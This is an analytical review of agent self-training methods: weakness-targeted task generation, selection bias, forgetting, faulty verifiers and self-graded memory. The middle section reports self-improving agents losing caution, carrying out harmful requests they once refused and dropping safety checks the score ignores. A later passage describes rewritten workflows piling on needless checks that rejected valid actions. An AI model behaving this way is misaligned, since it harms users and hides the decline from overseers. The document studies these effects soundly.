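In one of their tasks, a user asks for the price of a flight. The untrained agent guesses the airport codes, gets an error saying that no route exists, and gives up. Plain GRPO gives this rollout a reward of 0 and no explanation. SEAL checks each turn of the conversation with fixed rules and labels what went wrong, such as a missing call or an incorrect final state. It uses the labels in two ways:

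- It adds hints to what the agent sees in later training rollouts. A hint might tell the agent to fix the problem named in an error before trying again, but never includes the answer.
- It multiplies each rollout's advantage by a weight between 0.5 and 2, so that mistakes with a clear remedy tend to count for more.

All hints disappear in the test. The trained agent then looked up the correct airport codes by itself and found the price.

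Hu and colleagues tested the agents on 400 other BFCL tasks from four categories, including the one that CoEvolve uses. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 14.00 before training, 30.75 with plain GRPO and 40.25 with SEAL, so SEAL completed 38 more tasks than GRPO. SEAL also beat GRPO by 4.75 points on a smaller Qwen model and by 8.25 points on a model that already specialised in using tools. Training steps took about 7 percent longer with SEAL than with GRPO.

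The 38-task lead on the 7-billion-parameter model is too large to be explained by the choice of test tasks. If the two agents got different results on a quarter of the 400 tasks, as CoEvolve and GRPO did on AppWorld, chance would typically produce a gap of about 10 tasks. The tasks are four versions of each of 100 scenarios, so the test is less precise than its size suggests, but a gap of 38 would still be large.

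Not all of the improvement comes from adapting to the agent, however. Hu and colleagues also trained versions with fixed hints and versions that gave all failures the same extra weight.

| Hints during training | Same weight for all failures | Weight depends on the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 34.75 | 35.50 |
| Chosen from recent failures | 34.50 | 40.25 |

The version with fixed hints and equal weights doesn't adapt to the agent's mistakes, but it beats plain GRPO by 4 points. Compared with that version, the agent solves one fewer task out of 400 when only the hints adapt, three more when only the weights adapt, and 22 more when both do.

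Hu and colleagues suggest that better hints turn some groups of eight failures into mixed groups, which the weights can then act on. But mixed groups also produce a gradient under equal weights, so better hints should have helped on their own. Each cell in the table comes from a single training run, so one unusually good run could explain the pattern.

SEAL therefore supports the general idea that the details of an agent's failures contain useful information lost in a reward of 0. It doesn't test whether forgetting, rare-event or boundary signals are good guides to new tasks. It also suggests a comparison for CoEvolve that needs fewer resources, in which the explorer's analysis becomes a hint on an existing task instead of the basis for a new one.

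Scores from the two papers are not comparable. In the BFCL category that both papers used, the same untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 22 percent of the tasks in the SEAL tests and 13.5 percent in the CoEvolve tests. The SEAL tests used only half of the category, and the prompts and settings may have differed too.

### What UI-TARS-2 discloses about a larger system

Commercial developers also train agents in similar loops, but they publish less about what each part contributes. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent from the Chinese company ByteDance that operates computers and phones by looking at the screen. The agent's model has 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time.

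ByteDance calls its training loop a data flywheel. The latest version of the agent attempts tasks, and a check separates good rollouts from poor ones. The good ones become examples for fine-tuning, and the poor ones go into an earlier stage of training that teaches broad knowledge. People also supervise the agent while it works. At each step, the agent proposes actions, and an annotator accepts one or enters a better one.

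ByteDance periodically updates the agent that makes the proposals and the pool of tasks, so that the new data, collected with human help, targets the current agent's weaknesses. But the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* doesn't explain how the developers identify a weakness, and it includes no comparison with an untargeted pool of tasks.

The results it does report show how much reinforcement learning added after fine-tuning, but they don't isolate the effect of choosing tasks. On OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, reinforcement learning raised the score from 43.0 to 47.5. On a set of 15 games, it raised the average from 44 to 60 percent of a human player's score, although the agent got worse at three of the games.

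The training method may also affect how far CoEvolve's results apply to such systems. ByteDance used PPO, an older method in which a second model predicts the reward, because it did better than GRPO in preliminary tests. With PPO, a task can produce a gradient even when every rollout gets the same reward, as long as the second model mispredicted that reward. A boundary signal would then no longer mark exactly the tasks the agent is already learning from.

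## How training on detected weaknesses skews what the agent learns

An agent that uses its own results to choose what to practise will work on the weaknesses that show up in those results, which may not include its worst ones. Its benchmark score can therefore rise while it neglects something its users need.

### Three skills and one signal

Suppose 80 percent of users' requests need skill A, which the agent uses successfully 95 percent of the time. Another 10 percent need skill B, which it uses successfully half the time, and the last 10 percent need skill C, which it never uses successfully. The system runs eight rollouts of each task and writes one new task for every task that gets a boundary signal.

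| Skill | Share of use | Success rate | Share of all failures | Chance of a boundary signal | Share of new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.95 | 21% | 34% | 73% |
| B | 10% | 0.5 | 26% | 99% | 27% |
| C | 10% | 0 | 53% | 0% | 0% |

Skill C causes more than half of the agent's failures but gets no new tasks. Mastering it would raise the overall success rate from 81 to 91 percent, slightly more than perfecting both A and B would. Skill A gets most of the practice because it is so common that even its occasional failures produce many mixed groups.

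Forgetting signals would not fill the gap, since the agent has never solved a C task. Rare-event signals might fill it if the agent fails C tasks in several different ways, because each failure pattern may then be rare enough to fall below CoEvolve's 5 percent threshold. If the agent fails every C task in the same way, that pattern appears in 10 percent of rollouts, which is too common to trigger a signal.

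CoEvolve keeps the old tasks when it adds new ones, so C would not disappear from practice at once. If the training set starts with 100 tasks in proportion to use and 100 more are added in the mix above, C's share falls from 10 to 5 percent and B's rises from 10 to 18 percent. The next signals come from this altered set, so unless the agent has improved at B in the meantime, B will make up about 41 percent of the next batch.

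### Caution can disappear without a signal

An agent's results also contain no information about parts of the environment it has never visited, or about behaviour that the score ignores. Suppose an agent checks the recipient's details before each payment, but the verifier only tests whether the money arrived. The check adds steps without raising the score, so training may remove it. If that happens, the agent's success rate stays the same or goes up, so the results don't show that it has stopped checking.

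Several self-improving systems have lost caution in this way. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested systems before and after they had improved themselves on ordinary tasks. The one most like CoEvolve is SEAgent, which operates a computer and uses its recent failures to choose what to practise. After this practice, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

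Models that trained on coding tasks they wrote themselves also became less safe, and tests at every tenth step of one training run showed that safety declined gradually. The tasks contained nothing openly harmful. A round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its level before self-training.

The same thing can happen when the weights stay fixed. One coding agent refused 99.4 percent of harmful coding requests before it began saving strategies from its earlier work, and 54.4 percent afterwards. When Shao and colleagues told it to treat the saved strategies as references and not as rules, the refusal rate rose only to 66.9 percent. In another system, a program searched for the workflow that solved the most coding problems. The workflow it selected was to write three answers and combine them, and the refusal rate fell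 from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most dangerous.

These experiments compare each system with an earlier version of itself, so they don't show that choosing tasks by weakness caused the decline. Practice on randomly chosen tasks might have had the same effect. The experiments do show that a rising task score is no evidence that an agent has remained cautious.

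Yang and colleagues recommend safety filters and human review of new tasks wherever mistakes could be dangerous. These would keep harmful tasks out of training, but they would not have prevented a decline that came from harmless ones. The developer also has to run a separate test on every new version, using requests that the agent should refuse or handle carefully. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a suitable rule for robots, which is to keep a new version only if it beats the old one under conditions that training never uses. Repeatedly choosing versions with the same test gradually fits the agent to that test, so the developer has to refresh it and keep a final test in reserve.

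### Two kinds of selection bias

Choosing data by results creates two statistical problems, and they need different remedies.

The results that trigger a signal are not typical. The agent completes skill A 95 percent of the time, but a group of eight rollouts gets no boundary signal if all eight succeed. In the groups that do get one, the average success rate is only 85 percent. A developer who judged the agent by these groups would underestimate it at A. Using fresh rollouts of the same tasks removes this error.

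The mix of tasks in training also no longer matches the mix in use, and fresh rollouts can't fix that. The usual correction is the importance weighting described for rare events. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.80/0.73, or about 1.09, and B gets 0.10/0.27, or about 0.37.

If the agent succeeds on the new tasks as often as on the old ones for the same skill, it fails 17 percent of the new tasks. Weighting lowers the estimated failure rate in real use to 9 percent, although the true rate is 19 percent. Weighting can't correct for the missing C tasks because the data contains none. The unweighted estimate was closer only by luck, because the extra B tasks happened to offset most of the effect of the missing C tasks.

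#### Reserving a share for ordinary tasks

Weighting therefore works only if every kind of task has some chance of being selected. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) describes a method for choosing which items in a large collection to label. The method favours items a model is uncertain about, but mixes in uniform sampling so that every item has some chance of being selected.

If 10 percent of new tasks followed the pattern of real use, C would make up 1 percent of the new data and get a weight of 10. In a batch of 1,000, ten C tasks would stand in for 100, so the estimate would be unbiased but noisy. Raising the 10 percent to 30 would triple the number of C tasks and reduce their weight to 3.3.

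How much practice to target at detected weaknesses depends on how far the developer trusts the signals. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, point out that poor uncertainty scores can make targeted sampling less accurate than uniform sampling. Their method moves between the two depending on how good the scores are, and guarantees an estimate no worse than uniform sampling would give. This guarantee applies to measurement, and nobody has proved an equivalent one for how much an agent learns.

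A system has to record the probability of each choice at the time to be able to calculate weights later. *Agentic Routing* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's system that picks a language model for each step of an agent's work. The system logs the probability of each choice and uses these probabilities to reweight the outcomes when it trains the next version. It also sometimes tries a model it would not normally pick, because the log would otherwise contain little about the alternatives. The experiments measure the cost and quality of the agent's work, but not how much the reweighting helps.

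CoEvolve has no such probabilities for the tasks its language models write, but a developer could sort the finished tasks by skill and compare each skill's share with its share in real use. The developer would then see that C was missing.

#### When to correct and when to keep the skew

An estimate of how well the agent will serve its users must always correct for the skew. In training, the skew is often intentional, and correcting for it cancels the added emphasis on the weakness. If the system practises B tasks 2.7 times as often but weights each one by 0.37, they have the same total influence on the model as before, and the only gain is a less noisy update from B.

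Prioritized experience replay (Schaul et al., 2015) replays surprising experiences more often and shrinks the update from each to correct the resulting bias. The correction is partial at first and complete by the end of training. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) found that removing the bias from actively chosen data helped simple models, but that the bias could be useful for neural networks trained on little data because it offset overfitting.

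Correction matters most when the right action depends on how often something hidden is true. Suppose a user has two contacts called Sam, a roommate and a colleague, and "pay Sam" means the roommate 90 percent of the time. An agent that always pays the roommate fails only when the user means the colleague, so a system that targets failures will generate more of those requests. Once they make up 60 percent of the "pay Sam" tasks, always paying the colleague earns more reward in training. An agent that learns to do this will be right in only 10 percent of real cases.

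Jiang and colleagues (2022) analysed this problem for training programs that choose an agent's environments. They proposed a method that keeps the harder environments but optimises the agent for the real frequencies of the hidden facts. When a request contains everything the agent needs, as in "pay my roommate Sam", extra practice on difficult cases doesn't cause this problem.

### How practice on hard tasks can damage easy ones

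Most detected weaknesses involve hard tasks, and changes that help with those can harm easy ones. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with customer-service agents whose weights stayed fixed. Each agent followed a workflow of prompts and a sequence of steps. Yu and colleagues first built a workflow for simple requests to an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. GPT-5.1 then read failed attempts at complex requests and rewrote the workflow for up to three rounds.

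In one version, GPT-5.1 could change anything. In the protected version, it also received a description of what had made the original workflow succeed, including its main goals, its output rules and the mistakes it avoided. The table gives success rates after rewriting.

| Test tasks | Number | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, airline | 14 | 57.1% | 64.3% |
| Simple, shop | 30 | 43.3% | 56.7% |
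| Simple, telecoms | 24 | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Simple, average of the three | 68 | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Complex, average of the three | about 145 | 23.9% | 33.4% |

The 11-point gap on simple requests comes from solving 35 tasks instead of 27. With so few tasks and one round of testing, chance would typically produce a gap of about six. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, gave a similar result, solving 36 tasks instead of 31. These scores compare two rewritten workflows with each other, so they measure the benefit of protection, not how much the agent lost.

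The protected workflow also did better on complex requests, mostly those to the shop. If the rewriting had traded old skills for new ones, we would expect protection to hurt performance on these requests. Protection may instead have stopped GPT-5.1 from writing a bad workflow. GPT-5.1 kept adding checks to the unprotected version, each a sensible response to some failure, until the workflow rejected valid actions that looked slightly unusual and gave up on requests it could have completed.

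In Yu and colleagues' memory experiment, agents with fixed weights kept notes on how to solve mathematics problems. As a baseline, they averaged 83.9 percent on the topics they had covered. After they took notes on new topics, that average fell to 81.6 percent, or to 83.3 percent when the system protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful. When models trained on their own correct answers to medical questions, one subject after another, protecting the weights improved final accuracy by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

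#### The curvature argument

Yu and colleagues explain such losses mathematically. Suppose training has brought the agent to a point where its loss on old tasks is at a minimum. The slope there is zero, so a very small change barely matters. What matters for a larger one is how sharply the loss curves upwards in the direction of the change. If g is the gradient of the loss on the new task and η is the step size, the loss on old tasks rises by about

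(η²/2) gᵀHg

The matrix H describes how strongly the old loss curves in each direction. A step in a direction with curvature 100 does 100 times as much harm as an equally long step in one with curvature 1. Two new tasks that need equally large updates can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

The remedy is to penalise changes in the directions that matter to old tasks. Yu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the damage to those tasks. When the penalty strength λ is large, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/λ², while the update shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Doubling the penalty then cuts the limit to a quarter and the update to about half, so the agent gives up some learning for a proportionally larger reduction in the possible damage. In the medical experiment, the program placed the largest penalties on changes to the weights it estimated were most important to earlier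 subjects.

The proof covers small changes to numerical weights. A workflow is text and has no gradient, so the argument applies to workflows only by analogy. An agent mid-training is also seldom at a minimum of the loss on its old tasks. The slope of the loss then matters more than its curvature, and practice on a hard task may improve performance on an easy one.

CoEvolve keeps its old tasks in the training set, which gives it some protection, but less as the set grows. With 32 tasks per update, each task comes up about once every three updates in a set of 100, but only once every twelve or thirteen in a set of 400. Reviewing mastered tasks on a schedule, as in ReMind, would keep them from coming up so rarely.

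### Can practice create new solutions?

Skill C raises the more basic question of whether reinforcement learning can teach an agent something it could not do before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt at each, but the original models solved more with many attempts. The original models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did enable models to produce new ones.

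On this evidence, training makes an agent more reliable at solutions it already has but can make it lose some rare ones. That usually helps a user who gets one attempt. It is worse for a system that collects its own data, because later practice can only reinforce solutions that still occur. The earlier experiments by He and colleagues and by Plyusov and colleagues found a similar loss and showed that changing the rewards or the learning rate can reduce it.

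#### A reply that uses a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept that ordinary training has this limit and try to overcome it. They trained five models on mathematics problems in three rounds, each with three stages:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at every problem, and the program records how many it needs before its first success. It repeats this three times and averages the results.
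2. The program picks ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts, and ten just beyond what it solves in 256. A teacher writes solutions to these 20 problems, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. The model practises with GRPO on a range of problems that includes the hardest ones, along with enough easier ones to produce mixed groups.

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points compared with the original models. The new method raised it by 9.8 points, and single-attempt scores improved for all five models. The two methods differ in both the teacher's help and the choice of problems, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

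The result is mostly consistent with the earlier finding, since in both cases the new solutions could have come from a teacher. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can find such solutions without one. Cai and colleagues cite studies with more optimistic results, some from longer training and some from grading the reasoning as well as the answer. Grading the reasoning matters because pass@256 counts lucky guesses as correct. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 23 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts.

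For an agent, the first stage would take 76,800 rollouts (three sets of 256 attempts at each of 100 tasks), 2.5 times as many as CoEvolve uses in a whole run. The second stage would take much less compute, since CoEvolve already has tested solutions that the agent could imitate. For tasks like those in C, a few demonstrations might produce the first successes that GRPO needs. Nobody has tested this addition to CoEvolve.

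### How varied CoEvolve's tasks are

Several measurements by Yang and colleagues bear on whether targeted collection narrows the training data. One tests for repetition by comparing numerical representations of the requests' meaning to find how similar each request is to its nearest neighbours among the new tasks. Over twelve rounds of collection, the average similarity ranged from 15 to 29 percent. It averaged 22 percent in the first six rounds and 21 in the last six, so tasks within a round did not become more repetitive over time. If each figure covers only one round, as the large swings suggest, the measure would miss a task that repeats one from an earlier round.

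A second measurement, the relative energy distance, compares the new requests with a target set. It doubles the average distance between a new request and a target request, then subtracts the average distance within each set. Dividing the result by the average distance within the target set gives a percentage, which is zero when the two sets match. It averaged 0.95 percent and never exceeded 3.2 percent.

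A low relative energy distance can occur even when the new tasks have a serious gap. Suppose two requests for the same skill are on average 80 percent as far apart as two requests for different skills. In the three-skill example, the new tasks would then have a relative energy distance of only 1.0 percent from real use, although they leave out C completely. A low figure therefore rules out a wholesale change of subject but not the loss of one skill in ten.

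#### Similar and dissimilar tasks

Yang and colleagues also sorted new BFCL tasks by their similarity to the benchmark's own tasks and trained an agent on each group.

| New tasks | Average similarity to the benchmark | BFCL score |
|---|---|---|
| Low similarity | 38% | 56.5 |
| Medium similarity | 53% | 59.0 |
| High similarity | 65% | 56.5 |
| Mixed | – | 63.0 |

The high-similarity group scored below plain GRPO's 58.0, which suggests that CoEvolve doesn't work mainly by writing close copies of the test. The mixture beat each group on its own, so variety seems to help, but the evidence is modest. The mixture's lead over the medium group is eight tasks out of 200, and its score matches that of the standard CoEvolve run, which was also the best of several settings. Yang and colleagues don't say whether all four groups had the same number of tasks, so the mixture may also have gained from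 having more of them.

#### Transfer between benchmarks

Yang and colleagues trained a model in one environment and tested it in another, without further practice. If a model learns only the peculiarities of the first environment, training should not improve its performance in the second.

| Training | AppWorld score | BFCL score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.67 | 26.5 |
| CoEvolve on AppWorld | 35.71 | 45.0 |
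| CoEvolve on BFCL | 19.04 | 63.0 |

Practice on AppWorld added 18.5 points on BFCL, about half of what practice on BFCL itself added. Practice on BFCL added only 2.4 points on AppWorld, or four more tasks out of 168, which could easily be chance. One possible reason for the difference is that an AppWorld agent has to write code, read documentation and use one result to obtain the next, and some of that also helps with calling functions in BFCL. Practice on BFCL covers less of what AppWorld requires.

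The strong result is good evidence that training in one environment can produce general skills. It provides little evidence about the effect of targeted collection, because Yang and colleagues report no transfer scores for plain GRPO or random exploration, either of which might transfer just as well.

### Dividing the collection budget

A developer can prevent the worst gaps by splitting the training budget between different kinds of tasks, so that signals compete only within their own share. For robots, *Physical AI* proposes one share for situations that are common in use, one for those where the model is uncertain or makes large errors, and one for rare risks and new tasks. The monograph doesn't say how large each share should be.

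In the three-skill example, a batch of 100 new tasks might include 50 allocated in proportion to use, 30 from boundary signals and 20 for skills with no recorded success. Skill A would get about 62 tasks, B 13 and C 25. Finding skills with no recorded success requires a different trigger from CoEvolve's three signals, such as a list of app functions that no successful rollout has used. Those skills also need easier tasks, hints or demonstrations, because C's 25 tasks would produce no gradient if the agent always failed them.

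Separate budgets don't prevent a system from choosing tasks poorly within each one. It may favour short tasks because their success is easy to check, or fill a budget with near-copies of one task. Random noise and useless novelty can also distort its choices, as they can distort success rates and exploration bonuses.

*Physical AI* therefore recommends judging a collection strategy by retraining on the data it selects and comparing the result with reasonable alternatives at the same total cost. One of these should be stratified sampling, which draws a fixed number of tasks from each known category. For CoEvolve, that would mean setting quotas for each app and type of operation, regardless of the agent's results. This is a harder baseline to beat than random exploration because quotas already guarantee coverage, so any further gain would have to come from the signals.

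## What happens when the feedback is wrong

Targeted collection depends on the verifier to tell success from failure. If a task or its verifier is faulty, the agent can appear to have a weakness that practice never removes, so the system keeps collecting data on that task.

Suppose a training set has 90 sound tasks and 10 faulty ones, whose verifier passes half of all rollouts at random. At first the agent also solves each sound task half the time, so CoEvolve's boundary rule marks almost every task, and 10 percent of the marked tasks are faulty. After practice, the agent solves each sound task 99 percent of the time, and the rule marks only 8 percent of them. It still marks nearly all the faulty ones, so the faulty share of marked tasks grows as the agent improves, in this case to 59 percent.

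A language model looks for the agent's mistake in each marked rollout, even if the fault lies in the task. The explorer may then write new tasks around a weakness the agent doesn't have. CoEvolve's validation step removes some bad tasks, but it runs before the agent has produced any results that might expose a fault.

An agent is less likely to choose a task for practice if its verifier is consistently wrong than if the errors are inconsistent. If the verifier rejects every solution, the task never gives mixed results and never counts as forgotten. If it consistently rewards a wrong action, the agent may learn that action, appear to have mastered the task, and then fail correctly verified tasks that need the right action.

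### Mislabelled, rare and complex examples

Toneva and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 20 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs and counted how often an image classifier forgot each one. The network forgot the mislabelled images most often, and none of them was unforgettable. It forgot the same images much less when they kept their original labels, so the wrong labels caused the extra forgetting. This is probably because the network can memorise one frog as a "truck", but each update on correctly labelled frogs weakens that memory. A system that practised whatever the network forgot most would prioritise the mislabelled images.

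The second-split method by Maini and colleagues is meant to separate these errors from other hard examples by how soon a network forgets them when it trains on new data. The network forgets a mislabelled frog faster than a rare image because the new data contains many correctly labelled frogs that contradict the wrong label, but little that contradicts the rare image. An analysis of a simple linear model supports this, but also predicts that the model will forget rare examples if training continues long enough.

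Forgetting time works best together with learning time, the time the network took to learn an example. In a mixture of handwritten digits and photographs, only learning time separated the simple digits from the more complex photographs, and only forgetting time separated the mislabelled photographs from the correct ones. When Maini and colleagues varied the size of subgroups from 500 images down to 32, learning time reflected how rare a subgroup was, but forgetting time hardly did. The method also worked on text. Maini and colleagues list ten sentences from film reviews that a language model forgot early, and all ten had the wrong label, such as "Lacks depth" marked as positive.

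However, a network can also quickly forget a correctly labelled example. One network trained to tell horses from aeroplanes relied on the background, so the images it forgot first included horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds. Deleting those images as mislabelled would remove the evidence against relying on the background.

The method would be hard to apply to an agent because the agent would first have to solve every task, including the faulty ones. An agent can't learn a task through reinforcement learning if the task never gives a reward.

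### When the agent grades its own work

Where no program can check an answer, the agent or a related model often does the grading. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents with fixed weights that store each answer with their own grade and consult the stored answers later. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 31 percent of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 passed 41 percent and GPT-5.4-mini passed 54 percent. (These figures don't rank the models, because the procedure for establishing the truth differed.)

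The correlation between the stored grades and the truth was initially 0.22. Asadolahi and colleagues then had several checkers re-grade 300 of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, and lowered the stored grades that looked too high.

| Checker | Correlation of its verdicts with the truth | Correlation of stored grades with the truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering again | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Same model as a hostile judge | 0.22 | 0.25 |
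| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.81 |

A stronger judge or one from another company helped little, and a panel was no better. When all three GPT models agreed on a verdict, they were right only 21 percent of the time.

Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that the judges share the agent's blind spots. Their evidence is that the stronger judges' errors have a correlation of about 0.3 with the errors in the agent's own grades, compared with 0.05 for the retrieval check. But they measure both errors against the same truth, which by itself creates a positive correlation, even for a judge that tosses a coin. The table supports the simpler explanation that the retrieval check had information the agent lacked and the judges did not. That check can't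 help where no document contains the answer, as when an agent has to like the right songs in one user's account.

The environment can still reveal some mistakes without giving the answer. On BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by querying databases, Asadolahi and colleagues lowered the grade of a stored query if it failed to run reliably, returned nothing when there should have been an answer, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. About 90 percent of the queries they flagged were wrong. The agent answered 52.4 percent of questions correctly without memory and 54.0 percent with self-graded memory, so even poorly graded memory helped slightly. With the corrected grades, it answered 56.9 percent correctly. These checks would miss a query that runs properly and returns a plausible list for the wrong year.

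The same experiment gives an estimate of how errors build up. The agent's grader passed 76 percent of wrong queries and 90 percent of right ones. Asadolahi and colleagues estimate that an agent with only correct memories would be wrong 32 percent of the time. If that rate stayed constant, 28 percent of the memories it trusted would be wrong. But its error rate rose by 3.8 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of retrieved memories that were wrong. When this rise is included, the predicted share of wrong memories is 45 percent, close to the 42 percent they observed.

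The effect of the feedback may be weaker than this suggests. Without any memory, the agent was wrong 48 percent of the time, so the 32 percent figure may partly reflect easier questions for which the agent happened to retrieve correct memories. The error rate still rose with wrong memories among questions of similar difficulty, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

Self-made labels can also get worse as training continues. *R-Zero* (2025) starts with two copies of a model, one that writes mathematics problems and one that solves them, and uses the solver's most common answer as the label. The writer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match that label, and an answer with so little agreement is less likely to be right. The share of correct labels fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third. A boundary signal based on agreement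 between answers, with no outside verifier, would have the same problem.

### How a wrong lesson spreads through memory

A wrong lesson can come back after a developer deletes it. Suppose an agent stores the rule that the first search result is always the right contact. It then pays whoever appears first, and its memory fills with records of those payments. If the developer deletes the rule, a model that later summarises the records may write the rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

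Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the records and results of past runs but not the advice drawn from them. For each new task, the agent either uses old records directly or has a model write fresh advice from them, then discards that advice afterwards. They compared this with a version that stored the advice. Each version went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted new tasks. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

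| Model and test | No memory | Advice stored | Advice discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Storing advice cancelled nearly all the benefit of experience for Llama-4-Scout but a smaller part of it for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which did better than Llama-4-Scout without memory in both tests. A weaker model may write worse advice. But the comparison doesn't show that errors in the advice caused the loss, because sound advice written for one task can also distract a model working on another.

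Wang and colleagues looked for error reproduction more directly by tracing each new lesson back to the stored lessons that were in the agent's prompt during the runs that produced it. They flagged a lesson if the success rate of runs with it was at least 5 percentage points lower than that of runs without it. In most of the six settings, new lessons that traced back to a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by 55 percentage points in the largest case.

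This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Hard tasks could explain the flags on both the old lesson and the new one. A lesson could also be flagged after only three uses, when its success rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so a gap of 5 points means very little.

Discarding bad advice doesn't fully break the feedback loop, because the records still show what the agent did when it followed that advice. CoEvolve stores no written lessons, but it can pass errors on in a similar way. Training on a faulty task changes the agent's weights, the changed agent produces new rollouts, and the explorer writes more tasks from those rollouts. Deleting the faulty task later doesn't undo the change in the weights or remove the tasks that came from it.

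### Testing a lesson before keeping it

A true lesson can do harm in the wrong place. An agent that has just booked a return flight may learn to fill in two dates before searching, which is wrong for a one-way trip. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, require each lesson to state when it applies, what to do, what should happen and how to check it. Their system adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's results with and without it on three sets of tasks:

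- On 8 tasks where the lesson should help, the average score has to rise by at least 3 points.
- On 16 tasks chosen to expose misuse, such as similar requests that need a different action, the lesson may go wrong in at most 5 percent.
- On 16 tasks that the agent could already solve, the average loss may be at most 1 point.

If a lesson helps but fails on a recognisable group of tasks, the system narrows the condition for using it and tests it once more.

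In one run, the system accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped with their intended tasks, and these had gone wrong on 23 percent of the tasks designed to expose misuse. A system that tested lessons only on their intended tasks would have stored those 101 as well.

Removing the second set of tasks raised the share of accepted lessons that were harmful from 3.6 to 10.6 percent and lowered the average AppWorld score from 78.8 to 75.8. Using a language model instead of trials to judge the lessons lowered the score to 74.1, which was worse than removing any single set of tasks. The full system's score has a margin of about 1.7 points, so the smaller differences between versions could be due to chance.

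The trials are too small to detect occasional harm. With 16 tasks, a 5 percent limit allows no failures at all, because one failure is already 6 percent. A lesson that goes wrong on 10 percent of such tasks still has a 19 percent chance of passing. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 5 percent, a developer would need 59 tasks without a failure. (The accepted lessons had an average failure rate of 1.3 percent, which this limit would rule out with 16 tasks each, so some trials must have differed from the default settings.)

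Trials also miss situations outside the test tasks and any harm that the verifier doesn't check for. If the verifier checks only that a payment arrived, a lesson to stop checking the recipient could pass all three tests.

Each lesson takes at least 80 runs to test, since the agent attempts 40 tasks with it and 40 without. Tang and colleagues allow up to three candidate lessons per completed task, and testing all three would take at least 240 runs, almost as many as the 256 rollouts in a CoEvolve update. CoEvolve could instead compare the agent before and after each ten-update round of practice. A round takes 2,560 rollouts, so 80 more would add only 3 percent. But if the new version did worse, the comparison wouldn't show which of the many new tasks caused the decline.

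### A crash that looked like forgetting

An agent can also fail because the software around it has broken. In one experiment, *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with fixed weights that improved by rewriting its own scaffold, including the code that passes messages to the model. The agent made five passes through 80 training tasks and was retested on all 80 after each pass.

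| Version | Tasks solved | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 4 |
| After pass 1 | 38 | 7 |
| After pass 2 | 37 | 8 |
| After pass 3 | 42 | 6 |
| After pass 4 | 6 | 66 |
| After pass 5 | 43 | 5 |

After the fourth pass, at least 36 tasks that the agent had just solved would have triggered a forgetting signal. But the model had lost no skill, since its weights hadn't changed. The agent's new code inserted reminders into the conversation in a format that the rest of the program couldn't read. One repair changed the type of message but left its content in the wrong format, which the next repair fixed. The final version solved 38 tasks that the previous one had failed, but no longer solved one other task.

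In a system like CoEvolve, a crash could get a reward of 0, the same as a real failure, and the explorer would then write practice tasks for skills the agent still had. Recording crashes separately and excluding them from the signals would prevent this, but would miss faults that don't cause a crash, such as a tool that returns an outdated list. A developer can test for those faults by running an older version of the agent in the current environment. If the older version now fails too, the environment has probably changed.

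Some losses had causes other than the broken messages. The final agent solved 13 tasks that the starting agent had failed, and failed 4 that the starting agent had solved. One of those 4 still ended in an error. Each version has only one result per task, so chance probably explains some of the gains and losses.

### Rollback and human review

Saved versions let a developer undo a bad update. When Zheng and colleagues trained the same kind of agent only on exam questions, it solved 47 percent of the test tasks after three passes and none after five. Restoring the version saved after the third pass would have recovered that performance. A developer can easily notice a collapse to zero, but may not notice the gradual loss of one skill among many until several later updates depend on the faulty one.

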